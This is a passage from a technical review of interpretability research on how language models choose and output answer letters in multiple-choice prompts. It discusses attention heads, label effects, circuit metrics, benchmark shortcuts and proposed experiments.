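The heads aren't specific to persuasion. Sun and colleagues also tested prompts in which the added text was legitimate evidence that settled an ambiguous question. They patched each of Llama-3's 1,024 heads from the prompt with the evidence into the prompt without it. Patching L17H24 again had the largest effect, changing the answer to the supported option in 44.6% of 500 cases. Patching Gemma's decision head did so in 47.4%. The rates for Qwen's two heads were only 6.0% and 1.4%, because patching either one alone usually left "cannot be determined"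 as the model's top answer.

### A score on the options, read by a steady query

If a decision head copies whatever it looks at, the next step is to find out what directs its attention. Sun and colleagues approximated the match between query and key with just one direction on each side:

```
attention score of token j ≈ c · (u_q · r_final) · (u_k · r_j)
```

Here r_final is the state of the final token before the decision layer, r_j is the state of an earlier token, u_q and u_k are the two fitted directions, and c is a constant. The factor u_k · r_j, which they call the option-routing feature, is different for every option ending. The factor u_q · r_final is the same for all the options, and it was positive on every prompt they evaluated.

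Suppose the routing features of the four options are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0 (invented numbers). If the two shared factors multiply to 1, the first option gets 79% of the attention that goes to the four endings. If they multiply to 2, it gets 97%. The final token can make the head's attention sharper or more diffuse, but only a change at the options can make the second option get the most attention.

This is what early scoring requires. Chinchilla's correct letter heads needed a query that varied with the answer, but an almost constant query seems to be enough in a decision head, because the keys already differ in the relevant way. If the decisive head in Olmo also works like this, that would explain why the patches by Wiegreffe and colleagues had no effect before layer 24.

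The formula partly assumes its conclusion, because its query side is a single positive number and so can't represent a head whose ranking of the options depends on the question. The evidence is therefore how well this restricted formula reproduces the real attention. On new prompts in Llama-3, the token that the formula ranked highest got on average only 0.6 percentage points less attention than the token the head actually attended to most. In Gemma the difference was 6.8 points, so its query may affect the ranking somewhat more.

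Sun and colleagues also tested the feature by intervening on it. They removed the component along the routing direction from all the keys, then added a large amount of it to the line break after one option. They boosted each of the four options in turn, so a model that ignored the boost would choose the boosted option 25% of the time. Llama-3 chose it 56% of the time, Gemma 76%, OLMo 88% and Qwen 90%. Boosting random directions instead had no such effect. These figures come from a boost of eight standard deviations, far more than the feature usually varies, so they show that the feature can control the choice, but not that ordinary differences in it always do.

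In a more natural intervention, Sun and colleagues replaced "Christopher Columbus" in the argument with "a person" and left the answer options unchanged. They then patched attention-layer outputs at the option tokens between the two versions. Patching a few layers, most of them several layers before the decision heads, changed both the routing feature and the answer. When they held the decision heads' attention fixed during these patches, much of the change in the answer disappeared. The option tokens therefore receive information while the model is processing the options, and this information affects the answer by changing where the decision heads attend.

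All of this applies to prompts that put the question before the options. A model that can use both methods might use the same query regardless of the question whenever the options already carry scores, and a query that depends on the question only when they don't. Sun and colleagues' prompts could not have revealed the question-dependent query.

### Provisional scores, then selection

Most of these findings fit a two-step account. As it processes the options, the model gives each one a provisional score. At the final token, an attention head compares the scores and copies the identity of the winner, which later heads convert into a letter. This account also fits Wong and colleagues' patching results, if the final token draws on the separate scores and not on the winner recorded after the last option.

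On this account, asking whether the choice comes before or after the answer prompt is misleading. The scores usually determine which option the model selects, so the outcome may be predictable as soon as the list of options ends. But at that point the model hasn't yet used the scores to select an option, and the selection could still turn out differently.

Sun and colleagues have direct evidence that the same option states can lead to different answers, depending on how the final token reads them. They trained a small correction to the keys of the decision heads, applied only when the final token reads them, which left the states stored at the options unchanged. On questions not used in training, the correction raised accuracy after a persuasive argument from 53.7% to 75.1% for Llama-3 and from 48.8% to 90.1% for OLMo. Reversing it lowered Llama-3's accuracy to 22.2%. The options must therefore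 hold more than one relevant piece of information, though the second piece may be as simple as whether the argument promoted that option.

The options-first results fit the account only if it includes late comparison as a second route. The list experiment by Sen Sharma and colleagues supports this addition, since the mark they planted on a wrong item decided the answer only when the question came first. Their model seems to have used different methods depending on the order of the prompt. The overlap between heads in the LessWrong experiment is then unsurprising, since both routes have to produce the same letter.

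An account with two routes is harder to refute, because either route might explain what the other can't. But it makes one fairly risky prediction, that the routing feature can't single out the right option in an options-first prompt. The option endings come before the question there, so they can't carry information about it. If L17H24 still attends to the right ending, its query must now vary with the question, and the one-direction formula should fit badly. If it attends to the endings indiscriminately, some other head must make the comparison. Repeating Sun and colleagues' analysis with the question after the options would show which happens.

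### Experiments that could decide

One test is to block attention to the line breaks that end the options. In both prompt orders, a researcher would prevent every token after the list from attending to them, including the tokens of the answer prompt, which could otherwise pass the information on.

A fall in accuracy with the question first wouldn't be enough to show early scoring, because an option's last tokens also collect its content, which late comparison needs too. The options-first prompt is the baseline, since its line breaks can hold content but no scores. If the block lowers accuracy by 50 points with the question first and 10 with the options first, most of the 50-point loss probably comes from the missing scores. One-word options would make the contrast clearer, because the final token could still read the content from the colour word itself. But the block would miss any scores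 also present at the colour word, and Ok and Lee's results suggest that blocking attention can itself do damage.

A better test would set the two methods against each other without blocking anything. Let the question state that the ribbon is green, the button red, the cup white and the hat brown, and then ask for the colour of the ribbon. Before the answer prompt, replace the states of each option, in all layers, with states from a run that asked about a different object:

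| Option | Its states come from a run that asks about | Did the option fit that question? |
|---|---|---|
| A red | The hat | No |
| B green | The button | No |
| C white | The cup | Yes |
| D brown | The ribbon | No |

This adapts Sen Sharma and colleagues' design to answer letters. The final token can still attend to the original question, so the model should answer B if it compares the options there. It should answer C if it scores each option earlier, because white is the only option it processed under a question that option fitted. Simple word matching can't produce either answer, since all four colours occur in the question. The options also can't carry over a shared request for the wrong object, because each comes from a run that asked about a different object. The object names would need to have the same number of tokens.

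The logits of B and C would show how much weight each method has, even if one letter clearly wins. When the options come first, the same replacement should change nothing, because the option states are identical in all four runs, so this order serves as a check on the procedure. Accuracy in this order also shows how well the model can answer by late comparison alone. If a model answers C with the question first and still scores near 100% with the options first, it can compare at the end but normally relies on the scores it stored while reading.

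## Does the answer path depend on the letters A to D?

Most of the experiments so far used options labelled A, B, C and D in that order. With these labels, a model can find the right letter either by looking up the symbol printed beside the option it has picked, or by relying on the third option in an exam question nearly always being C. Only the first method should carry over to lists with other labels, such as Q, Z, R and X, because the second is learned from A to D.

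Most of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested could do the Colors task with the labels A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X or 1/2/3/4, so habit can't be the whole explanation. But with unusual labels, a model might reach the answer by a longer route or with a weaker signal, and accuracy wouldn't reveal that.

### Chinchilla's correct letter heads with new labels

Lieberum and colleagues had compressed the queries and keys of Chinchilla's correct letter heads to three directions, which they found using prompts with the labels A to D. If these directions encode "nth item in a list", they should also work with other labels. The team tested this by changing the prompts and patching the compressed heads' attention again.

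The compressed heads still worked about as well when full stops or semicolons replaced the line breaks between options, or when the prompt lacked its introductory line about a knowledgeable AI. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The team concluded that the three directions contain something general about lists and something specific to A, B, C and D.

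The uncompressed queries and keys did better than the compressed ones on random capitals. So the drop is partly due to fitting the compression to A to D, and the heads may use further directions for other letters. This problem is worse for the values, which encode the letter to copy, because three directions that distinguish A, B, C and D need not distinguish O, E, B and P. Compressed values did work poorly with new labels, so the team left the values uncompressed in these tests. They also mention that each head's output passes through only 128 dimensions, which might not be enough to write every possible label.

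Numbers were harder still for Chinchilla, which did poorly with the labels 1 to 4 even without patching, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. In a check that Lieberum and colleagues call anecdotal, the values at the number labels looked intact, but the heads barely attended to them. The heads apparently could have copied the labels but failed to find them. The test also changed more than the labels. Chinchilla's tokenizer would have turned "(1)" into a single token, so the team used "1:" instead, rewrote the end of the prompt and counted several forms of each answer, including the word "one".

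### Same directions, shorter vectors

The geometry of the queries and keys suggests why random letters work only partly. As before, let q' and k' be what remains of a query and a key after subtracting their averages. Their match depends on their lengths and on the angle between them:

```
q' · k' = |q'| · |k'| · cos(angle)
```

Lieberum and colleagues compared the vectors from altered prompts with the original clusters for A, B, C and D. In L40 H62, the keys usually pointed in nearly the same direction as before, so the key for the second label resembles the old key for B even when the label is E. The queries were less consistent, but their cosine similarity with the original clusters was mostly above 0.6. The vectors were shorter along these directions for random letters than for A to D, and shorter still for numbers.

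Shorter vectors can make a large difference because attention depends exponentially on the match. If the right label's match exceeds that of each other label by 4, it gets 95% of the attention that goes to the four labels. If q' and k' both shrink to half their length and keep their directions, the gap falls to 1 and the share to 48%, which is still more than any other label gets but less than the three wrong labels get together.

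This can't fully explain the failure with numbers, where the heads put little attention on any of the four labels. Part of each query normally matches any label, whether or not it is correct, and that part apparently didn't match the numbers.

### Expected letters come before printed ones

With Q/Z/R/X, vocabulary projection showed that two of the three models Wiegreffe and colleagues examined closely, Olmo and Qwen, first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although none of these letters were in the list. They then switched abruptly to the printed letters, Olmo at layer 29 of 32 and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. The same happened with another random set, O/E/B/P. The three worked examples in each prompt also used the unusual letters, but they weren't enough to prevent this.

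If the early letters encode list position, C should be the most probable of the four when the third option is right. If A, B, C and D all become more probable, the model may only have encoded that the answer should be a letter, in which case the early probabilities would be weak evidence of its choice.

The results with numbers are evidence against a simple position code. When the labels were 1 to 4, the scores for A to D stayed negligible throughout. If "third" always resembled "C", it should have done so here too. The early letters therefore seem to depend on the kind of label in the prompt. Olmo may first produce the usual letter for an option, then correct it once it has retrieved the actual label.

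The labels O/E/B/P can test this, because B is usually the letter for the second option but here labels the third. If Olmo guesses from position, then when the second option (E) is right, B should rise first and then fall as E rises. When the third option (B) is right, C should rise first and then fall as B rises.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the switch only for Olmo and Qwen. They also plotted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Q/Z/R/X but don't report that it went through A to D first, so that step doesn't seem to be necessary. Llama also did best with moved answers and random letters in the accuracy counts by Mueller and colleagues.

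The switch happens late in Olmo, which has only two layers left after layer 29 to raise the printed letter above everything else. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a late switch could be why some models struggle with unusual formats. However, their curves include only questions that the models answered correctly, so the curves can't show whether wrong answers come from a switch that fails or happens too late.

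### Why layer 29 and not layer 24?

Patching also points to layer 29. When the final token's state was replaced with one from a prompt that used Q/Z/R/X or O/E/B/P, Olmo's output changed decisively to the new letter only from layer 29 onwards. With A to D in both prompts, the change came at layer 24. Wiegreffe and colleagues take the difference as evidence that Olmo settles on the answer letter at a later layer when the labels are unusual.

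However, the two experiments also differ in what the patched state must carry to change the answer. A state that carries only "second option" can be enough when both lists run from A to D, but the state must already carry the new letter when the lists have different labels.

Patching from prompts labelled A to D into prompts labelled 1 to 4 helps to separate these effects, because the correct option stays in the same position. Layer 29 was again the key layer. The transferred letter was an ordinary one, so rarity can't explain why it became decisive so late. This fits Wiegreffe and colleagues' suggestion that layer 24 encodes the position and layer 29 the symbol.

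If so, Olmo may complete the answer symbol at about the same depth whatever the labels are. The difference between layers 24 and 29 would reflect what the patches had to transfer, and the clearest sign that Olmo handles unusual letters differently would be that the projections first favor A to D before the actual labels.

The contrast with numbers doesn't show whether layer 24 holds the right option's position or its content, "yellow", because both were the same in the two prompts. Stronger evidence for position comes from Mueller and colleagues' patches of the ordering variable, which worked in other models when the position and the letters changed together.

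### Shuffled letters at the label tokens

Another way to test the role of the letters is to keep A to D but print them in a different order, as Wong and colleagues did with colour questions. For each layer, they plotted the states at the label tokens along the first two PCA directions. With the usual order, the states clustered by label, but these clusters could reflect either the letter or its place in the list.

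When the letters were shuffled, the plots for Llama-3.2 3B were still ordered mostly by each label's position in the list, rather than by its letter. The plots for Qwen3-8B changed substantially, and Wong and colleagues interpret the new pattern as a mixture of list position and alphabetical order.

In both models the first option differed from the others. One suggested explanation is that a model reading the first label has no earlier label to compare it with, so it may not yet represent the label as the nth item of a list. Dai and colleagues' plots of the ordering ID show a similar exception for the first item.

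These plots are a weak test of what the models use. Two components can leave out much of the information, so Qwen could have a clean position code in a third direction that varies less. The plots also show only the labels and leave out the final token. On the last part of the prompt, Wong and colleagues' four-way probe gave similar results for both models: its predictions matched the position first and the printed letter later. Llama and Qwen may therefore represent the labels differently and still go through the same two steps.

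### How much accuracy depends on the labels

A different code inside the model matters in practice only if it affects the answers. Yang, Jian and Li (2025) tested this in *Option Symbol Matters* by giving five text models the same questions with different answer labels. The questions came from MMLU and from two levels of RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams. The table shows percent accuracy on the easier RACE level.

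| Model | A to D | i to iv | 1 to 4 | x1 to x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.9 | 26.0 | 39.1 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 65.2 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 64.7 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 83.8 | 80.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 78.5 | 65.7 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.4 | 54.5 | 79.3 | 79.0 |

Yang and colleagues call this option symbol bias and found an average gap of about 10 points between the best and worst labels, with a maximum of 25.9 for Mistral. Most of the gap comes from Roman numerals. Without them, the average over all models and question sets falls below 4 points, and the gap never exceeds 2.2 for LLaMA3-8B and Mistral. These two models hardly depend on the letters A to D themselves, but they perform especially poorly with i, ii, iii and iv, perhaps because "i" is also a pronoun, as Yang and colleagues suggest.

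Yang and colleagues then looked for the attention heads behind the bias in LLaMA2-7B. They patched one head at a time between prompts that differed only in their labels and measured the change in the right answer's logit. A few heads, mostly in layers 15 to 25, had clear effects. The two strongest attended mainly to the labels, and one of them attended more to the label the model then chose. Yang and colleagues argue that such heads cause the bias by relying too much on the labels.

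The patching doesn't establish that, because if two prompts differ only in their labels, patching will pick out any head that carries the label to the output, including heads that work correctly, and so would pick out Chinchilla's correct letter heads too. Switching heads off is more informative. When Yang and colleagues set the outputs of the 32 heads with the largest effects to zero, accuracy on the easier RACE questions rose from 26.0% to 35.8% with Roman numerals but fell from 46.9% to 43.7% with A to D. At least some of these heads were therefore lowering accuracy with Roman numerals.

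### Copy heads and broken tokens

Models that answer questions about images, a task called visual question answering (VQA), show a similar dependence on labels. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* measures how much more attention a set of copy heads gives to the top label than to the runner-up. The table reports this margin for questions from V*Bench, which asks about details in high-resolution images.

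| Labels | Attention margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.651 | 80.1% |
| Uppercase letters | 0.648 | 79.6% |
| Greek letter names | 0.620 | 76.7% |
| Numbers | 0.543 | 75.5% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.3% |

The correlation between margin and accuracy is 0.93, and it is equally high on a second dataset with four of these label sets. With only four or five data points, though, a correlation this high can easily arise by chance. On the second dataset, Roman numerals had a smaller margin than numbers but slightly higher accuracy.

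The direction of causation is also unclear. Heads that spread their attention over several labels could make the model more likely to output the wrong one. But if the model is uncertain about the answer for some other reason, that would also spread the heads' attention. Distinguishing the two would require sharpening the heads' attention artificially and checking whether accuracy rises.

Some accuracy drops come from tokenization rather than from how a model represents lists. Depending on the tokenizer, "(A)" can become the tokens "(A" and ")", so the token "A" never appears in the list even though the model has to output it. In formats where this happened, average accuracy fell by 43.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and by 30.6% for LLaVA-OV. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL did not have this problem. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the label separate, and the model's accuracy varied least across formats.

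### Rare formats, mixed codes or separate routes

The simplest explanation is the training data. Lieberum and colleagues note that Chinchilla was probably trained on many lists labelled A, B, C, D and very few labelled X, P, B, G, so it may have learned a stronger code for the common labels. The late switch in Olmo and Qwen fits this explanation, since the letters that came up first were the ones most often used as labels.

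Rarity alone doesn't predict which labels work, though. Greek letter names are unlikely labels for exam questions, yet they did slightly better than numbers on V*Bench. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* argues from this result that exposure during training can't be the only cause. The argument holds for exposure to multiple-choice questions, but a model could have learned the order of "alpha, beta, gamma, delta" from ordinary text. Similarly, x1 to x4 may do well in text models because the digits give the position directly.

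One worked example also helped LLaMA2-7B far more with some labels than with others. On the easier RACE questions, it raised accuracy with number labels from 39.1% to 52.4%, close to the 54.3% the model reached with A to D. With Roman numerals, accuracy rose only from 26.0% to 30.1%. It should have risen more if the model only needed to see an unfamiliar format once.

A mixed code would explain more of the internal evidence. Suppose the match between the final token's query and a label has two parts:

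```
match = position match + letter match
```

In an ordinary list, the third label is also C, so both parts point to it. If the third label is R, only the position part does. The query still points in roughly the right direction, but the match is weaker, as Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla. Qwen3-8B's plots also look like a mixture of the two, while Llama-3.2 3B seems to rely more on position.

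This explanation predicts that shuffling the usual letters will cause more errors than using letters from outside the set, and that the errors will go to the label that normally stands in the right option's place. Take the list C white, B grey, A black, D brown, with black as the right answer. The position part of the query favours the third label, A, but a letter part learned from ordinary lists would favour C, which now labels white. If only rarity matters, there's no reason to expect the model to choose C in particular.

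The case for wholly separate mechanisms is weaker. Chinchilla's correct letter heads were inactive when the labels were numbers, but Chinchilla also answered badly, so there's no sign that another set of heads took over. LLaMA2-7B improved with Roman numerals after Yang and colleagues switched off 32 heads, which suggests that other components can carry some of the answer. But with A to D the model lost only about three points, so those components may serve both kinds of label.

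## Do results from artificial questions hold for natural ones?

Researchers trace how models answer colour questions, hoping to learn how they answer ordinary exam questions. How far the results carry over depends on the claim. The layers that output the letter on a colour question may well do the same on an exam question. It's a stronger claim that the model also finds the right option in the same way, because the right option on a colour question is very easy to find. Even if both claims hold when the prompt asks for a single letter, a model might work differently when it answers in full sentences.

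### The same layers on three datasets

Wiegreffe and colleagues gave their three models the 105 colour items, 1,000 items from HellaSwag and 1,000 from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, all in the same format. In Olmo, vocabulary projection showed the right letter rising at largely the same layers on all three datasets, although the model's accuracy differed a lot between them. Llama and Qwen gave similar results, though the key layers were different in each model. Wiegreffe and colleagues take this to support the idea that the same mechanisms promote the letters however difficult the task is.

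The patching results agree but cover only Colors and HellaSwag. For MMLU, the evidence shows where the letter becomes readable, not where the choice becomes decisive. In Olmo, these two points were several layers apart. The curves also include only questions the model answered correctly, so they leave out a larger share of a hard dataset than of an easy one.

On the harder sets, the Olmo base model gave the right letter a smaller and more variable lead. The same mechanism could still be at work, because when the model is uncertain between B and C, the same heads can raise both letters and so shrink the lead. One could check this by using only the HellaSwag questions on which the model is as confident as it is on Colors. If the layers' relative contributions still differed between the two sets, uncertainty couldn't be the reason.

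Agreement between datasets on which layers matter is also coarse, because different heads within a layer could produce the effect on different datasets. The evidence that a single head produces the layer-24 effect comes only from HellaSwag.

### A request that works in another prompt

A study of a related task shows that the same layers can matter across tasks while the heads that matter differ. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) patched the final token in 18 models, from GPT-2 with 125 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion. Each prompt in their collection, ORION, contains a context and a request for one item in it. The collection's 15 datasets cover six domains: question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, pattern matching and type hints in program code.

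Suppose one prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. Another tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The experiment saves the final token's state from the Valencia prompt and inserts it at the same layer of the Paris prompt. In Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the outcome depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Output | What the state carried |
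|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | Nothing that changed the answer |
| 15 and 16 | Paris | The request for the city |
| After 27 | Valencia | The finished answer |

The middle row is the surprising one, because "Paris" is the answer to neither prompt. The later layers applied the request from one prompt to the story in the other, and were as accurate as the model is on normal questions.

Variengien and Winsor found this pattern in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task they examined, all of which were chosen because the model was right more than 70% of the time. In those 98, the mixed answer got at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives to a right answer, measured at the best layer. The main exception was an abstract pattern-matching task in large models.

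The transferred request can override a misleading prompt. When the story contained a distracting Russian sentence repeated seven times, Pythia-12b found the right city in only 15.5% of cases. Replacing the final-token state with one from a clean prompt raised this to 97.5%.

If lettered lists work the same way, the final token of a colour question would first hold a request, such as "the colour of the ribbon", and later layers would apply it to the list. The failed patches before layer 24 in Olmo fit this idea, since both prompts contained the same request. But ORION's six domains don't include lettered multiple choice. Its basic question-answering prompts also differ in order, with the story before the question, so they are closer to the options-first prompts, in which the model has to compare late.

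Variengien and Winsor also moved a request from a prompt with the question first into one with the story first, and the request still worked there. So the final token apparently holds a usable request even when the question comes early. The experiment doesn't measure how much the model relies on that request when the options already carry scores.

In Pythia-2.8b, the division into layers didn't extend to single heads. The components that wrote the answer changed with superficial details of the prompt. For instance, some heads retrieved the city when it had a particular name, such as Cusco, but contributed little for other cities. If heads can depend on the name of a city, they could easily depend on whether an option is a colour or the end of a story. The match between Colors and HellaSwag at layer 24 is good evidence that Olmo determines the letter at the same depth on both, but weaker evidence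 that it uses the same components.

### Circuits for colours and for science questions

Mueller and colleagues looked for circuits on their colour questions and on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. They score a search method with two measures, both based on faithfulness. Let k be the share of the model's connections that the circuit contains, and f(k) the faithfulness of a circuit of that size:

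```
CPR = area under the curve f(k), for k from 0 to 1
CMD = area between f(k) and the line f = 1
```

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits depart from the whole model's behaviour in either direction, so 0 is best. If faithfulness is 0.5 for all circuits with less than half of the connections and 1.5 for all larger ones, CPR is exactly 1, which looks like a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5.

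The table shows two search methods and a baseline of random circuits. One method ranks the connections between components by their estimated effect on the answer, and the other ranks individual neurons.

| | Gemma, colours | Gemma, ARC-Easy | Llama, colours | Llama, ARC-Easy | Llama, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | 100% | 79% | 92% | 93% | 79% |
| CMD, connections | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
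| CMD, neurons | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CMD, random | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| CPR, connections | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| CPR, neurons | 1.71 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| CPR, random | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Searching over connections works about as well on easy science questions as on colour questions, and somewhat worse on hard science questions. When the search is over neurons, Llama's circuits have the highest CPR in the table on colour questions but do no better than random circuits on science questions. Tests on colour questions alone would have made the neuron method look very effective in Llama.

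Small circuits have little effect on the scores. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and circuits with more than a tenth of the connections account for 90% of the area under the curve. The random baseline would get a CPR of 0.25 even if its circuits reproduced nothing until they contained the whole model, because the curve is a straight line between the last two sizes (50% and 100%). A circuit like Chinchilla's 45 components, less than 1% of that model's heads and MLPs, would fall in the part of the curve that adds little to the scores.

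The figures for ARC-Challenge are also unstable. On a second, private set of 586 questions, the connection method's CPR fell from 0.98 to 0.31, close to the random value of 0.25, while its CMD stayed at 0.22. The two measures use differently selected circuits, so one can change without the other. But such a large drop in CPR between two samples from the same dataset suggests that the circuit doesn't generalise or that something went wrong in the evaluation.

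Similar scores on ARC-Easy and the colour questions don't show that the two tasks share a circuit, because Mueller and colleagues found each circuit on one task and tested it on other questions from that task. Their list position results have the same limitation. The best scores for the position variable are only 5 to 7 points lower on ARC-Easy than on the colour questions, but DAS learned its directions separately for each dataset.

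A cross-task test would find the circuit on colour questions and use it on science questions. Keeping only that circuit and replacing everything else would probably fail, because colour questions need no scientific knowledge, so the circuit need not include the parts that supply it. A fairer test would restrict only the final token to the colour circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. If the model still gave the right letters, the two tasks would share the last part of the path. The closest thing to such a result is Lieberum and colleagues' remark about shared components for MMLU questions and word fragments in Chinchilla.

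Any measure of overlap would also need a baseline, such as the overlap between circuits found from two samples of the same task. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, one team found that the same connection could help on some samples of a task and hurt on others. The team kept only the connections whose effect had a consistent sign. For Gemma, this gave a CMD of 0.07 on colours and 0.03 on ARC-Easy, similar to the earlier method's scores. If two samples of colour questions produce different circuits, a partial overlap between colours and science may be the most one can expect.

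### What a colour question leaves out

One of the ARC questions asks how a tiger gets its stripes. The options are "from its environment", "from its food", "from its offspring" and "from its parents". To answer, the model has to recall that animals inherit such traits and infer that this applies to stripes. It also has to tell parents from offspring, which are both relatives. On a colour question, none of this is necessary, because the prompt states the answer and the distractors have nothing to recommend them. (Even matching the repeated word is enough.)

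The colour task skips most of what happens before the transformer has a preferred option, and so does the causal model that Mueller and colleagues tested. The causal model's good position scores on ARC-Easy suggest that Llama and Gemma also work out the answer's position in the list on science questions, but don't show how.

Wong and colleagues' probe transferred from science questions to colour questions, so the two kinds share a signal before the letter stage. But the model could arrive at that signal in different ways, for example from a repeated word in the colour questions and from what it learned about genetics in the science questions.

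The most serious omission is probably that colour questions don't require the model to compare options. When a question has two plausible options, the answer may depend on which one the model rates higher, but only one option fits a colour question. Experiments on colours therefore can't distinguish a model that compares options from one that only detects a match.

Researchers could add these demands one at a time. A question could name an object without stating its colour, which requires recall, or say that the ribbon is the colour of grass, which also requires an inference. The distractors could include "lime" when the answer is "green". If the decisive layer stayed the same, the result from the simplest questions would be much more likely to hold for natural ones. If the layer changed, researchers would know which demand caused it.

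### Natural questions have shortcuts too

Benchmark questions are a flawed standard for comparison because models can answer some of them from the options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 only the four answer options, without the question, for items from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5% right.

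The figures come from older models and may not apply to current ones. But Wiegreffe and colleagues did most of their detailed work on attention heads using HellaSwag. As Balepur and colleagues point out, people wrote that dataset's correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so style alone can reveal the answer.

They checked several explanations. To test for memorisation, they used prompts that only a model that had seen the test could answer. One, for example, printed the right answer next to all four letters. The models beat the baseline in only one case, and only barely. They then had the models judge each option alone as true or false, and converted the verdicts into a score comparable to ordinary accuracy. If a model calls two options true and one of them is right, it gets half a point, as if it had guessed between them. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than when the models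 saw all four options together, still without the question. Cues within single options therefore don't explain everything, and the models seem to use relations between the options too.

Sometimes a model can even infer the missing question. In one test, LLaMA had to guess a missing ARC question and then answer its own guess. In 43 cases, it chose the right option and one of the options answered the guessed question. The guess had the same meaning as the original question in 42% of those cases. Inferring the question is closer to reasoning than to exploiting a flaw in the data.

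The kind of shortcut affects where in the prompt the information can appear. The model could record a stylistic cue within an option at that option's line break, even before the question appears. A cue that depends on a relation between options is available only after the model has processed those options. If an experiment on HellaSwag finds early signals at the option boundaries, they might reflect style. Colors largely avoids this problem because its distractors are other colour names picked at random.

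A simple control would be to run every benchmark item without its question and discard those that the model still answers correctly. The remaining items would better test whether the colour results hold for questions that the model has to read. The model would have answered some of the discarded items by lucky guessing, but losing them does little harm. This control may matter more as models improve, since the larger models in Balepur and colleagues' study tended to do better without the question.

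### When the model answers in words

The accounts of the answer path all concern the first token after the prompt. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), whom Wiegreffe and colleagues cite, write in their title that first-token probabilities "do not match text answers in instruction-tuned language models". For example, a model may give C the highest score of the four letters but start its reply with "The" and go on to answer B.

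Two things can cause such a mismatch. The four letters may all be improbable, so their ranking has little to do with what the model is about to write, and an experiment on them studies an output the model wouldn't produce. Or the model may favour C at first and change its answer as it writes, in which case the experiment studies a real preference that doesn't decide the reply.

In Mueller and colleagues' results, accuracy sometimes depends heavily on the scoring rule. They scored each model by its top token overall and by its top choice among the allowed answers. On colours, GPT-2 Small got 6% by the first rule and 30% by the second. On the sentences about Mary and John, Llama got 71% and 100%. But on colours and both ARC sets, the two scores for Llama, Gemma and Qwen never differed by more than a point. These models do output letters when a prompt ends with "Answer:", so the results for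 formatted questions aren't an artefact of the scoring. That conclusion doesn't extend to chat prompts that don't demand a letter.

A little evidence suggests that answers in words also appear abruptly. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) applied vocabulary projection to TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit plausible falsehoods. The models had to continue with the text of an answer. The tokens of both right and wrong answers stayed improbable through the earlier layers and then rose at the same layer, much as Olmo's MLPs raise all four letters together. This result doesn't show where the models chose between the answers, and it has no bearing on symbol binding because no labels are involved.

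Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, pose a harder problem. If the model has already written "tigers inherit their stripes, so the answer is D", an attention head could copy D from that sentence without using the option list. This might be the same head that reads labels in the formatted task. But the model would have made its choice earlier, during the reasoning, perhaps gradually over many tokens, so patching the last token before the final letter would show only the copying.

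To find out when the model chooses, one could interrupt its reasoning after each sentence, add "Answer: (" and record the letter it gives. If the letter is always D, the model may have chosen D before it wrote anything. But the interruption could itself produce the choice. Wong and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the words before the answer cause the model to turn its judgements of the options into a letter. If so, the model might output D when interrupted without having represented D in any form a moment earlier.

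Changing the text or the internal states just before the final letter would be more informative:

| Change before the final letter | Output if the model reads its own reasoning | Output if the model reads the option list |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning names B instead of D | B | D |
| Patched option endings favour B instead of D | D | B |

Patching the option endings before the reasoning starts would test whether the early scores affect the reasoning. If the model then argued for B, the scores would still matter, even if the final letter came straight from the text, and the colour results would describe how the model comes to argue for one option. If the patch changed nothing, they would describe a process the model uses only when it must answer without reasoning first. The experiments behind the four accounts can't distinguish between these possibilities, because their prompts all require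 the letter immediately.

### Small models and a few families

The open models in these studies are mostly small, and none of the models studied is a leading one in 2026. Wiegreffe and colleagues' main results come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, Mueller and colleagues' from models with at most 8 billion, and Wong and colleagues' from two models, with 3 and 8 billion. Lieberum and colleagues studied a 70-billion-parameter model, but it was a closed one from 2022. Studies of large open models, such as the LessWrong experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, covered only part of the answer's path.

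Size may affect how a model organises its work across layers. In most of the models that Variengien and Winsor tested, the request for a simple pattern-matching task was ready at an earlier layer than the requests for other tasks. In Llama 2 70B, the requests for all the tasks were ready in the same narrow range, layers 39 to 43. They don't know whether the model's size or some detail of its architecture explains the difference.

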